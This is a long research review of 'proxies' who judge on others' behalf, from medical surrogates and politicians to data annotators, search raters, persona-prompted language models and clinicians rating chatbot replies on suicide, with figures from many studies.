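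Many couples may see little need for such discussions. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, studied 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over, more than 80% of whom thought they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes "rather" or "very" well. When asked how important it was to their partner to choose where to die, 42% got even the general direction wrong. Only 7.5% made that mistake about living without pain, but nearly everybody wants that.

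Their confidence was somewhat related to their accuracy. On three questions, people who thought they knew their partner's medical wishes very well averaged about half a correct answer more than people who admitted they didn't. In the *Clever Hands* experiments, by contrast, students' sense of their partner's influence was almost unrelated to how much they relied on their own knowledge. A doctor could reasonably take a surrogate's doubts seriously, but shouldn't treat confidence as proof that the surrogate knows what the patient wants.

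### Rating somebody else's life

A surrogate may know a patient's values well and still misjudge what living with a disability would be like for them. In a 2017 study that Clayton and colleagues reviewed, surrogates predicted less accurately when they and the patient differed about the quality of life in the imagined condition. People who already live with a disability can say how good their lives are, and their answers are often much more positive than other people expect.

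In *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury* (1994), Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues asked American emergency staff to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, whereas 92% of people with such injuries were. The staff were predicting their own feelings rather than a patient's, but they were also likely to treat patients in the first hours after an injury. In *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (2021), Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues surveyed 714 American doctors, and about 82% said that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people.

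Relatives know the person far better, but they can err in the same direction. White-Koning, Arnaud and colleagues (2007), in *Determinants of Child-Parent Agreement in Quality-of-Life Reports*, compared the answers of 500 European children with cerebral palsy, aged 8 to 12, with those of their parents. On average, the children rated their lives higher than their parents did in eight of ten areas. Parents who found parenting very stressful tended to give lower ratings, which suggests that some were partly reporting their own difficulties. But when parents gave higher ratings than the child, the main explanation was the child's severe pain. Parents can evidently miss suffering as well as happiness, so simply adjusting every relative's rating upward wouldn't work.

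A common reply is that disabled people's ratings reflect adaptation. They may have lowered their expectations, or they may now use "good" to mean "good for someone in my condition". If so, a doctor's lower rating might be closer to the truth.

In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) had dialysis patients and healthy people record their moods repeatedly during ordinary days, so nobody had to sum up their life on a scale. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people had expected them to be. So the patients seem to have adapted to dialysis and actually felt better than others imagined, not just described the same misery in more cheerful words.

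Lowered expectations are a harder problem, because a person can be in a good mood and still have given up things that matter. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that nobody can dismiss a disabled person's satisfaction as mere adaptation without independent reason to think the disability made their life worse, because the reasoning would otherwise be circular. That seems right, though such reasons sometimes exist, for example when someone in a bad institution has never seen an alternative.

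Much of this dispute is irrelevant to a proxy. If a woman considers her life good and her doctor reports that she considers it bad, the doctor is wrong about her opinion, however she came to hold it. Adaptation matters more when a healthy person says they would rather die than live with paralysis. They may well feel differently a year after an injury, so a surrogate who accurately repeats the old statement could misstate their current preferences.

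### Politicians' estimates of their voters

Wegner's team suspected that some leaders sincerely mistake their own views for the will of the people. Researchers can test this by comparing politicians' estimates of public opinion with survey results.

For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), Broockman and Skovron asked 3,765 American state legislative politicians in 2012 and 2014 to estimate their constituents' views, covering nine issues in all. Politicians from both parties thought their constituents were much more conservative than they were. Republicans overestimated their constituents' conservatism by more than Democrats did, even within the same district.

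Projection could explain the Republicans' error but not the Democrats'. A Democrat who mistook their own views for the voters' should have overestimated how liberal the voters were. Broockman and Skovron suggest that the people who contact politicians are unrepresentative. Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators, above all fellow Republicans. This would lead politicians in both parties to overestimate how conservative voters were, and Republicans to do so by more. A politician who relied entirely on what constituents said could therefore be badly wrong without substituting their own preferences. In the truth and bias model, the error that both parties share belongs in the constant rather than in the weight on the politician's own preference.

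Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative than They Really Are?* that a majority of 866 representatives from Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland also overestimated how conservative voters were. Using data from the same four countries, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Inaccurate Politicians* that politicians were hardly better than ordinary citizens at estimating public opinion, and that they misjudged their own party's voters too.

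Some evidence also points to projection. In *Projection in Politicians' Perceptions of Public Opinion* (2023), Sevenans, Walgrave and colleagues found that politicians' estimates of public opinion leaned toward their own opinions. In *The People Think What I Think* (2024), Furnas and LaPira studied unelected Americans with political influence, such as lobbyists, civil servants and journalists. Their estimates were about as inaccurate as politicians', but the errors followed each person's own views, as projection predicts, rather than all leaning conservative. The conservative error that politicians share may be absent in this group because constituents write to legislators more than to lobbyists.

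These studies can't separate projection from one-sided contact as cleanly as a blind test separates a facilitator's answers from a typist's, because researchers can't assign opinions to voters and politicians. A politician whose estimate of voters' opinions matches their own view may be projecting, or may have friends and donors who all agree with them. Both causes probably operate. Hearing from a random sample of voters would correct for one-sided contact, but might do less for a politician who reads their own view into whatever the voters say.

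### Imagining and asking

People often try to understand others by imagining themselves in their place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), described several tests of this to 336 people, and about two thirds expected it to make judgements more accurate. The researchers then ran 25 experiments, with tasks such as spotting fake smiles and predicting which activities a partner would prefer. Imagining the other person's perspective did not reliably improve accuracy, and overall slightly reduced it.

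The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how far the other would agree with 20 opinion statements, on a seven-point scale. One group could use any strategy. A second group first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were living it. A third group spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements, then made their predictions separately.

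| | Own strategy | Imagining | Asking about every statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the partner's real opinions | .50 | .39 | .81 |
| Exactly correct, out of 20 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| Number they thought were exactly correct | 12.6 | 13.5 | 14.8 |
| Confidence, out of 10 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 7.6 |

People naturally predict an answer better just after hearing it but, worryingly, they didn't seem to notice the difference. Those who had asked were scarcely more confident than those who had only imagined the answer, so someone relying on their own confidence would have little reason to stop imagining and ask. The students whom Wegner's team told to empathise had a similar problem, since they credited their partner with answers that were entirely their own.

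The predictions also resembled the predictor's own opinions more after asking (.53) than with people's usual strategies (.35), presumably because many partners agreed with the predictor. Resemblance to the proxy's own view therefore does not by itself show substitution.

Some participants asked about only half the statements. They did as well on those as people who had asked about all 20, but no better than usual on the others. The statements were deliberately unrelated, and asking about related ones would probably have helped more with the rest. Still, this result may partly explain why general conversations about values help surrogates so little. A man who knows that his wife values her independence may not know whether she would accept a feeding tube. But there must be other reasons too, because the directives about specific medical situations in Ditto's trial didn't help either.

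The answers also have to reach the people who make the decisions. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed New Mexico voters about a spending proposal and sent randomly chosen state legislators letters with the results for their districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. But in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Kalla and Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to look up their constituents' opinions online. Only 11% did, and they were no more accurate about those opinions afterward. The New Mexico letters may have worked better because they required no searching and concerned a decision the legislators were about to make.

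## Annotators who rate on behalf of other people

Annotators usually can't ask the person they are judging for, whereas a wife can ask her husband whether he would want a feeding tube, and a legislator can survey the district. Researchers therefore check annotators' work by putting the same question to that person or to people from the same group. They call answers from the person concerned first-party labels and answers from anyone else third-party labels.

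If an annotator's label differs from the answer given by the people they represent, the annotator was probably wrong. They may have misread the text, relied on a stereotype or reported their own view. To identify substitution, researchers also need the annotator's own view of the same item, so that they can check whether the wrong labels lean toward it. Without that view, researchers can show only that people disagree.

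### Guessing what offends the other party

In vicarious annotation, raters label an item as they think members of another group would. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, used this method on comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. They recruited 753 American raters, split fairly evenly between Democrats, Republicans and Independents. About 20 raters judged each comment, including at least six from each political group. Each rater said how offensive they found the comment and how offensive they thought members of the other two groups would find it. The resulting dataset, VOICED, has 2,310 comments: 600 that mention guns, 600 that mention abortion, and 1,110 that the researchers chose without regard to topic.

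One comment said that Trump and everyone "associated with the insurrection" should be in prison. Most Republican raters found it offensive and expected Independents to feel the same, but most Independents didn't. This mistake is consistent with Republicans projecting their own reaction onto Independents, but they didn't assume that everyone shared it, since they correctly expected Democrats not to be offended.

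The table shows the agreement between groups' majority labels on the 1,110 general comments, measured by Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Who predicted whom | Predictions compared with the group's real reactions | Predictors' own reactions compared with the group's |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats predicting Republicans | 0.37 | 0.34 |
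| Independents predicting Republicans | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Republicans predicting Democrats | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Independents predicting Democrats | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Republicans predicting Independents | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Democrats predicting Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The right-hand column shows how well each group would have done by giving its own opinion as its prediction. Both columns average 0.39, so trying to imagine the other group's reaction hardly helped.

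This could have happened because raters reported their own reactions, or because they set those aside and relied on an equally inaccurate idea of the other group.

The abortion comments offer some evidence of shared stereotypes. Independents and Republicans agreed fairly well about what would offend Democrats (0.57), but their predictions matched Democrats' actual reactions no better than chance (0.00 and −0.05). The two groups' own reactions agreed less closely (0.36), so they probably weren't just reporting those as their predictions. Independents also predicted Republicans' reactions badly (0.15), and would have done much better by giving their own reactions instead (0.36).

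These figures should be read with some caution. Democrats and Independents had the most similar reactions to the general comments, but their own reactions on abortion showed surprisingly little agreement (0.03). On guns, nearly every comparison was close to chance, even between the groups' own reactions, so there was little for anyone to predict.

Agreement among proxies can be misleading. On the general comments, Democrats and Independents agreed with each other about what would offend Republicans (0.49) more than either group agreed with Republicans. Weerasooriya and colleagues point out that a company whose moderators were all Democrats and Independents would get fairly consistent judgements about Republicans, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that its moderators understood what offends them.

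### What cohesion measures can show

Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, reanalysed VOICED, which they describe as having 2,338 comments. They measured how far raters from one group agree among themselves (in-group cohesion) and how far they agree with another group (cross-group cohesion). The ratio of in-group to cross-group agreement is above 1 when raters agree more with their own group. When Democrats predicted Republicans' reactions, the ratio was 1.35, the highest of the six pairings. The Democrats' predictions were somewhat consistent with each other but didn't match Republicans' own reactions.

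Pandita's team found that Independents predicted Republicans' reactions better than Democrats did. The team compared majority labels using Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa. Alpha between predictions and Republicans' actual reactions was 0.354 for Independents and 0.247 for Democrats.

The Independents' advantage may not extend to every topic. In the original paper's figures, Democrats did very slightly better than Independents on the general comments, and neither group beat chance on guns. Independents were clearly ahead only on abortion (0.15 against −0.01), which probably accounts for much of their lead.

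Pandita and colleagues suggest that developers on a tight budget could use Independents to approximate the views of both parties, but an agreement of 0.354 seems too low for that. The majority of non-Republicans' own reactions agreed with Republicans at 0.394. For Independents, the majority of other people's own reactions agreed at 0.488, whereas neither party's predictions did better than 0.323. The comparison isn't quite fair to the predictions, because the combined groups had more raters, which makes their majorities more reliable. Still, it gives developers little reason to pay for predictions instead of opinions. Pandita and colleagues also warn about dog whistles, coded insults that most people outside the targeted group don't notice, and a stand-in would be a poor judge of those.

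Cohesion can't show how much weight raters give their own preferences. Democrats might agree with one another about Republicans because they all report their own reactions or because they all believe the same stereotype, and cohesion would be high either way. But VOICED is public and contains each rater's prediction, that rater's own reaction and the target group's real reactions, so researchers could estimate the weight with the truth and bias model without collecting new labels.

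### Asking authors what they felt

Annotators often label the emotion in a piece of writing, and developers use the labels to train systems meant to recognise what the writer felt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared such labels with the writers' own. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who marked the emotions in their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six strangers and five language models also labelled each post. Three of the strangers shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these.

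The annotators' agreement with the people who wrote the posts ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The annotators did best when a post named the feeling with words such as "happy" or "thank you". Other posts contained far fewer clues. One author introduced a ringneck dove called Toki, with a smiley, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, but a reader might well see only a picture of a bird.

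Annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race agreed with the author slightly more than those who didn't, with a median kappa of 0.28 compared with 0.24. The difference was statistically significant, but much too small to make annotators from the author's own group reliable judges of how the author felt.

The language models did somewhat better overall, with a median kappa of 0.32, mostly because they marked more of the right emotions. Averaged across emotions, they found 50% of those the authors had marked, compared with 29% for annotators from the author's group, and both were correct in 38% of their choices. The scoring may have favoured the models. An emotion counted only if a majority of annotators chose it, so two people who picked "joy" and "excitement" for the same post could cancel each other out. The models agreed with one another more often, so they lost fewer answers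 this way.

Li's results show disagreement, but they don't show that annotators substituted their own feelings. Nobody asked the annotators what they would have felt if they had written the post, so an annotator who missed the love for Toki may have been indifferent to birds or had too little information.

The authors' labels aren't a perfect standard either. Some authors chose "neutral" for posts with obvious emotional language, and they were labelling posts up to a year old. But authors are still much better judges of their own feelings than strangers are. Third-party labels would be the right ones for a developer who wants to know how a post comes across to other people.

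### Searchers and hired judges

Search companies have had the same problem for longer. They pay people to judge which web pages best answer a search that somebody else typed, and use the judgements to test and tune their search engines.

Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, compared these judges with the searchers. Paid judges contributed 23,530 searches from their own Google histories. They later compared pairs of result lists for their own searches and for other people's, without being shown whose search it was. In five experiments, the researchers made one list worse, for instance by moving lower-ranked pages up or by dropping a word from the search.

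In all five experiments, people chose the better list more reliably for their own searches than strangers did, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The searchers' advantage was small, at most about 0.05 on a scale from −1 (always choosing the worse list) to +1 (always choosing the better one). Even so, using searchers would have cut the number of judgements needed to detect a difference by more than 40% in two of the experiments, though it would not have reduced the number in another.

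"Better" here meant closer to Google's usual ranking. A searcher who really preferred a page that Google ranked 42nd would have counted as mistaken, so the experiments may have underestimated how well searchers knew what they wanted.

A sixth experiment is more worrying because it tested a real change to Google's search algorithm. Strangers rated the change fairly negatively, while people judging their own searches were roughly neutral, as were measurements from live users. A company that relied on strangers' ratings might have rejected a change that its users didn't mind. Chouldechova and Mease couldn't reveal what the change was, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

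Outsiders' mistakes don't always matter. Chouldechova and Mease cite a study from 2000 in which Voorhees compared judgements by the people who wrote the search topics with judgements by other people, and found that the choice of judge made little difference to which search systems scored higher. If outsiders misjudge every system's results in the same way, the best system can still score highest. Their mistakes matter more when two systems differ in exactly the respect that outsiders misjudge.

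Some of these errors come from ignorance rather than personal preference, so they don't count as preference substitution. In another study that Chouldechova and Mease review, Kinney and colleagues found that people without special knowledge judged programming and biomedical searches using a shortcut, paying too much attention to whether the search words were prominent on the page. Researchers still rely on such judges because they are much easier to find than experts. The students who labelled 32,375 pairs of topics and documents for *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) hadn't written the topics and weren't experts on them, and the researchers warned that their labels might be less reliable as a result.

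*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes work at Microsoft's search engine Bing that used real searchers' labels as the standard for judging other people's labels. The paper gives an example of an error that more labels can't fix. Some people type a company's name to get to its website, and judges who don't realise this won't reward the search engine for putting that site first.

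"Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences" tested raters against about 2.5 million pairs of search results in about ten languages. Employees, contractors and members of the public had rated these results for their own searches. The best crowd workers were 19% more accurate than typical crowd workers at matching the searchers' preferences, and Microsoft employees who specialised in measuring search quality were 24% more accurate. GPT-4, then one of the most capable language models, was 28% more accurate, at a twentieth of the crowd workers' cost.

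The comparison somewhat favors GPT-4, because Thomas and colleagues chose its instructions for producing labels that matched those of real searchers, whereas typical crowd workers had received minimal training. Wording had a large effect in a separate test, which used labels from the people who had written the search topics. The researchers paraphrased one set of instructions in 42 ways. GPT-4's kappa was 0.64 with the original wording and ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 with the paraphrases. The better versions weren't obviously better to a human reader, so without first-party labels the researchers would have had no good way to choose among them.

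### What annotators are told

Chouldechova and Mease told their judges to choose "the side you would prefer if you were the user issuing the query". Judges could follow this instruction in two ways. Suppose a vegetarian judge gets the search "best restaurants in Lyon". The judge might imagine being in Lyon with their own tastes, and prefer the list with more vegetarian restaurants. Or they might imagine what a typical visitor to Lyon would like. If the searcher wanted sausages, the first approach would substitute the judge's preference for the searcher's, even though the judge had followed the instruction.

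Small changes in the question can change whose view an annotator is supposed to give. Most of these examples are adapted from Coyne:

| Question | Whose view it asks for |
|---|---|
| Which answer best fits company policy? | The developer's |
| Would most people find this offensive? | The public's |
| Which answer do you prefer? | The annotator's own |
| Which answer would you prefer if you were the user? | The user's, or the annotator's own in the user's situation |
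| Is this answer offensive? | Unclear |

In papers from 2022, leading AI companies gave their annotators different roles. OpenAI described the aim of InstructGPT as following the user's intention, but its researchers also wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They drafted the labelling instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a chat room, and generally preferred applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers didn't select annotators for agreement, and let them interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". DeepMind asked annotators whether an answer broke particular rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice".

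Selecting annotators who agree with the researchers probably reduces the influence of the annotators' own tastes, but it brings the labels closer to what users want only if the researchers know what users want. An annotator who gives no weight to their own preferences could still give the wrong answer for the user by faithfully reporting what OpenAI's researchers would say.

Coyne thinks that many instructions leave the annotator's role unclear. OpenAI told its labelers to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but did not say whose standards to apply. If a user asks for a rude joke and the model writes one, an annotator thinking about company policy might reject it, one thinking about the user might approve it, and a third might go by their own sense of humour. The reward model then learns from all three labels as if the annotators had answered the same question.

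Coyne suggests that this confusion could partly explain why annotators often disagree so much. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading published papers, none of which measured it. A developer could test it by randomly assigning annotators different versions of the question and comparing the labels. If "Is this offensive?" and "Does this offend you?" produced almost identical labels, annotators would seem to be reading the first, vaguer question as a request for their own view.

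If a company selects annotators who agree with its staff and then presents their labels as the public's judgement, it may seem less responsible for harmful outputs than it is. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", in which an organisation appears to hand over a decision that it still controls.

Substitution can also happen after the annotators have finished. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, studied ratings of possibly offensive comments. Five people rated each comment, giving only their own opinions. Members of the group that a comment targeted often disagreed with the majority, but the five might include only one of them, or none. Averaging the ratings misrepresents no one if the developer wants to know what the annotators thought. But if the developer treats the average as the targeted group's opinion, the majority's view replaces the group's, even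 though none of the annotators claimed to speak for the group.

Fleisig's team trained a model to identify the group a comment targeted and to predict how annotators from that group would rate it. Its error was 22% lower than that of a model that ignored who the annotators were. This is good evidence that the disagreement among annotators was systematic and not just carelessness. But the annotators never predicted one another's ratings, so the study doesn't measure how well they would have done as proxies.

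### Language models that play a person

Developers increasingly use language models in place of annotators, and sometimes tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person. Such a model is a second-order proxy, since it uses patterns learned from many people's writing to imitate someone from a short description. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2, a model from 2023, eight personas based on the people who had labelled a set of abusive conversations with chatbots. Seven of the eight human annotators most resembled the same persona, a white British woman called Olivia. The eighth most resembled another white woman from the UK, and the other six personas weren't the closest match for anybody. In a second dataset, of tweets about Brexit, the persona of a male Muslim migrant most resembled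 two annotators from a comparison group of researchers with Western backgrounds. The personas also agreed with one another much more than the human annotators of those tweets did. Sarumi and colleagues cite a warning, apparently from Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), that language models can misrepresent marginalised groups or make their members seem too alike. These results suggest that the model's default answers were replacing those of the people it was imitating, which is close to substitution, although a model's defaults needn't be preferences. Comparing its answers with and without a persona to those of real people would show how strong the effect is.

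Describing a person to a model seems to help little. Li's team told their language models the author's age, gender and race, and the improvement was tiny. Thomas and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 it was a search quality rater slightly reduced its agreement with the people who had written the topics, and asking it to simulate five judges reduced it further. A model's confidence isn't a reliable guide either. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which a model chose a label that no human annotator had chosen. Among the four small models tested, the larger ones were more confident in these labels. Newer and larger models may well be better at imitating people, but developers would need real people's answers to find out, and such answers can also improve the imitation. When Fleisig's team trained a model on thousands of real ratings, adding the annotators'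 demographic details and their answers to a short survey reduced its average error from 0.88 to 0.69 points on a five-point scale. The survey answers alone helped as much as the demographic details alone, so a developer might learn as much by asking people about their experiences online as by asking about their race or gender.

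## Raters and red-teamers who speak for vulnerable users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, roughly 1.2 million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. It would be cruel to ask people in that state to compare two draft replies, so developers use clinicians, paid testers and other language models to judge whether the chatbot answers them well. Children don't work as annotators either, and raters who happen to be ill or in debt usually judge replies meant for everybody.

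### Advice that looks safe until the judge knows who asked

Advice about money or health can be harmless for one person and dangerous for another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a safety rating changes when the judge learns about the person who asked.

1. They collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and personal finance. Language models picked out the requests for advice and turned them into general questions that anyone might ask. The researchers kept six questions for each of eight themes, such as debt management and home ownership.
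2. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions, knowing nothing about the user.
3. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems that made each other worse, such as low income, chronic illness and isolation. The researchers chose three profiles per level for each theme, or 72 in all.
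4. OpenAI's o3, another language model, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with a particular profile.

Without a profile, o3 rated the answers at about 5, or "safe". Given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it rated the same answers at about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". This happened with all three chatbots and in both subjects. For users of medium vulnerability, ratings of health advice fell by about a point and ratings of financial advice hardly changed. For the least vulnerable users, ratings stayed the same or rose slightly, so o3 wasn't marking answers down whenever it had more to read. A judge who knows nothing about the user has to imagine one, and o3 seems to have imagined someone without serious problems.

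Because real users often mention their circumstances, Kempermann's team tested in a second study whether adding one, three or five facts from the profile to each question would solve the problem. They chose the facts from two rankings of 14 kinds of fact for each theme. Ten professionals ranked them by importance for safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The two top fives shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance, compared with about 1.8 for two random lists. Even five facts raised the rating for highly vulnerable users only from 3 to almost 4, about a point below the rating o3 gave without a profile.

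The users in that ranking exercise said what they would disclose, and they weren't necessarily vulnerable. Someone with large debts might be too ashamed to mention them.

This study uses proxies twice. Professionals imagined vulnerable people's lives, and then a language model, o3, estimated how the advice would affect those people. Nobody asked people living in such circumstances whether the profiles were realistic or the advice dangerous. If the profiles and o3's ratings reflect the same stereotype, for instance that poor people can't follow a budget, that stereotype accounts for part of the drop from 5 to 3. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts, and they warn against relying on the exact numbers.

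Some evidence suggests that the direction of such ratings is more trustworthy than their size. For *Mind Companion* (2026), eleven mental health professionals rated ten pairs of replies, each with one from GPT-5.2 and one from a human therapist. A language model that judged the same pairs gave GPT-5.2 an overall score of 6.65, compared with the professionals' 5.30, but agreed with them about which replies were better. The two-point drop is about right if o3 is too generous by the same amount with and without a profile, but nobody has tested that assumption.

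### Clinicians who rate replies to people in distress

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its 2025 update by writing ideal replies, rating ChatGPT's replies or advising on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

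The range of agreement, like the accuracy of medical surrogates, has to be compared with chance. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement if the clinicians approved half the replies, but 68% if they approved 80%, in which case the observed agreement was little better than chance.

OpenAI also writes detailed guides to what a good reply looks like, asks outside experts to review them, and runs automated tests of how well its models comply. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests in which language models do the grading. The company writes the rules, clinicians comment on them and a model applies them, so the judgment of a reply can be several steps removed from the person in distress.

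OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that let ChatGPT remember warning signs from earlier conversations. Clinicians advised on when to create a summary and how long to use it. The company reported a 50% improvement in safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but gave no figure for how often clinicians agreed. It reported user preferences only for everyday chats, where the summaries made no meaningful difference.

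In an independent study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, including empathy and the potential for harm, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Their agreement was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. The correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values under 0.40 usually count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might support suicidal thoughts or reinforce hallucinations, and least about replies concerning ADHD.

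Agreement was worst on whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5, and gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be offering therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a reply a 4, the first nearly always gave it a 2, and the average of 3 would represent neither opinion.

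These are differences in professional philosophy, and longer training might only pressure one psychiatrist into adopting another's. But the psychiatrists also had to imagine the recipient, and one of them said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The judge in Kempermann's study had the same difficulty when it lacked a profile.

Clinicians agree much better when they have a checklist. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety benchmark called VERA-MH on 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation using a 30-item form that covered, for example, whether the chatbot had clearly asked about suicidal thoughts. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.77. A language model using the same form agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict at 0.81. The clinicians still gave different ratings a quarter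 of the time, and the most common disagreement was between best practice and high potential for harm.

The checklist is a likely explanation for the higher agreement, though the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it. An item about whether the chatbot asked a direct question leaves little room for a rater's own philosophy, but whoever wrote the item had already decided that asking directly is right. High agreement therefore shows that clinicians can apply the checklist consistently, but not that the checklist describes what helps a suicidal person. All the clinicians also worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the benchmark.

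Bentley's team invited people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or mental illness to comment on the form, but not to rate the conversations. Jafari's team didn't ask them for ratings either, though it points out that patients, carers and peer supporters might have quite different standards. No study seems to have directly compared how clinicians and people who have lived through a suicidal crisis rate the same replies.

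*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) comes fairly close. Its participants rated answers from language models and human therapists, and those with more than ten years' experience of therapy were more positive than others about the answers from Llama, Meta's language model. Even participants who could identify the language models' answers rated them higher. The professionals in the *Mind Companion* study also preferred the language model's replies to the therapist's, so the two groups may agree on that broad comparison. But the studies used different questions and models, and people with years of therapy have not necessarily been in danger.

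### Matching raters and testers to the group at risk

Another approach is to recruit proxies who resemble the people at risk. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind in *STAR* (2024). In January 2024, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a company chatbot, trying to make it break particular rules. For the rules against hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group by race, gender or both. The researchers assigned half of those attacks to members of the target group and half to outsiders.

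Two annotators then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule, and a third stepped in if they strongly disagreed. The annotators normally belonged to the target group too, but the researchers gave some conversations to outsiders for comparison.

| | Members of the target group | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who said the chatbot broke the hate-speech rule | 50% | 41% |
| Annotators who said it broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% |
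| Attacks that broke the intended rule | 26% | 29% |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% |

Only the difference on hate speech is statistically significant in this table. In the paper's tables, the rates for both rules combined are 45% for members and 38% or 39% for outsiders, which is also a significant difference, but the main text gives 30% for outsiders. The combined rate for outsiders is also slightly lower than either of their separate rates, which is impossible for an average. The hate-speech result is therefore safer to rely on.

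Members of the target group objected more often than outsiders to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders were more likely to accept a disclaimer as a sign that the chatbot had behaved properly, but they objected more often when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark.

The percentages can't show who was right. Weidinger and colleagues give two reasons to favour the target group's judgement. The first is that its members know the relevant insults better. This is a claim about accuracy, so more evidence could support or undermine it. The second is that people have a stronger claim than outsiders to decide which statements about them are offensive. That would hold even if outsiders could predict their answers perfectly, just as people would keep the right to vote even if opinion polls became very accurate.

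Matching the attackers made no clear difference to how often they succeeded. This is weaker evidence against matching than it seems. The researchers hoped insiders' attacks would be more *realistic*, and success rate doesn't measure realism, since an outsider with a crude but effective trick would score well.

About 44% of participants in Weidinger's study reported a disability, a category that included anxiety and depression. The researchers could have matched on disability, but they limited the target groups to race and gender to keep the instructions manageable.

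### Who recognises an insult to disabled people

In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 175 ableist comments, which demean or discriminate against disabled people, and 25 that were not ableist. Four language models, 130 disabled Americans and 60 non-disabled Americans rated how toxic and how ableist the comments were on ten-point scales.

| Average rating by | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
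|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |

Disabled people rated the ableist comments about a point higher than non-disabled people did. The two groups rated the other comments almost the same, so the disabled participants weren't just harsher overall. The choice of comments may have widened the gap, however, because the researchers looked for remarks that disabled people had already called out online or reported in earlier studies. The non-disabled participants were also giving their own opinions, and might have come closer to the disabled participants' ratings if they had been asked to predict them.

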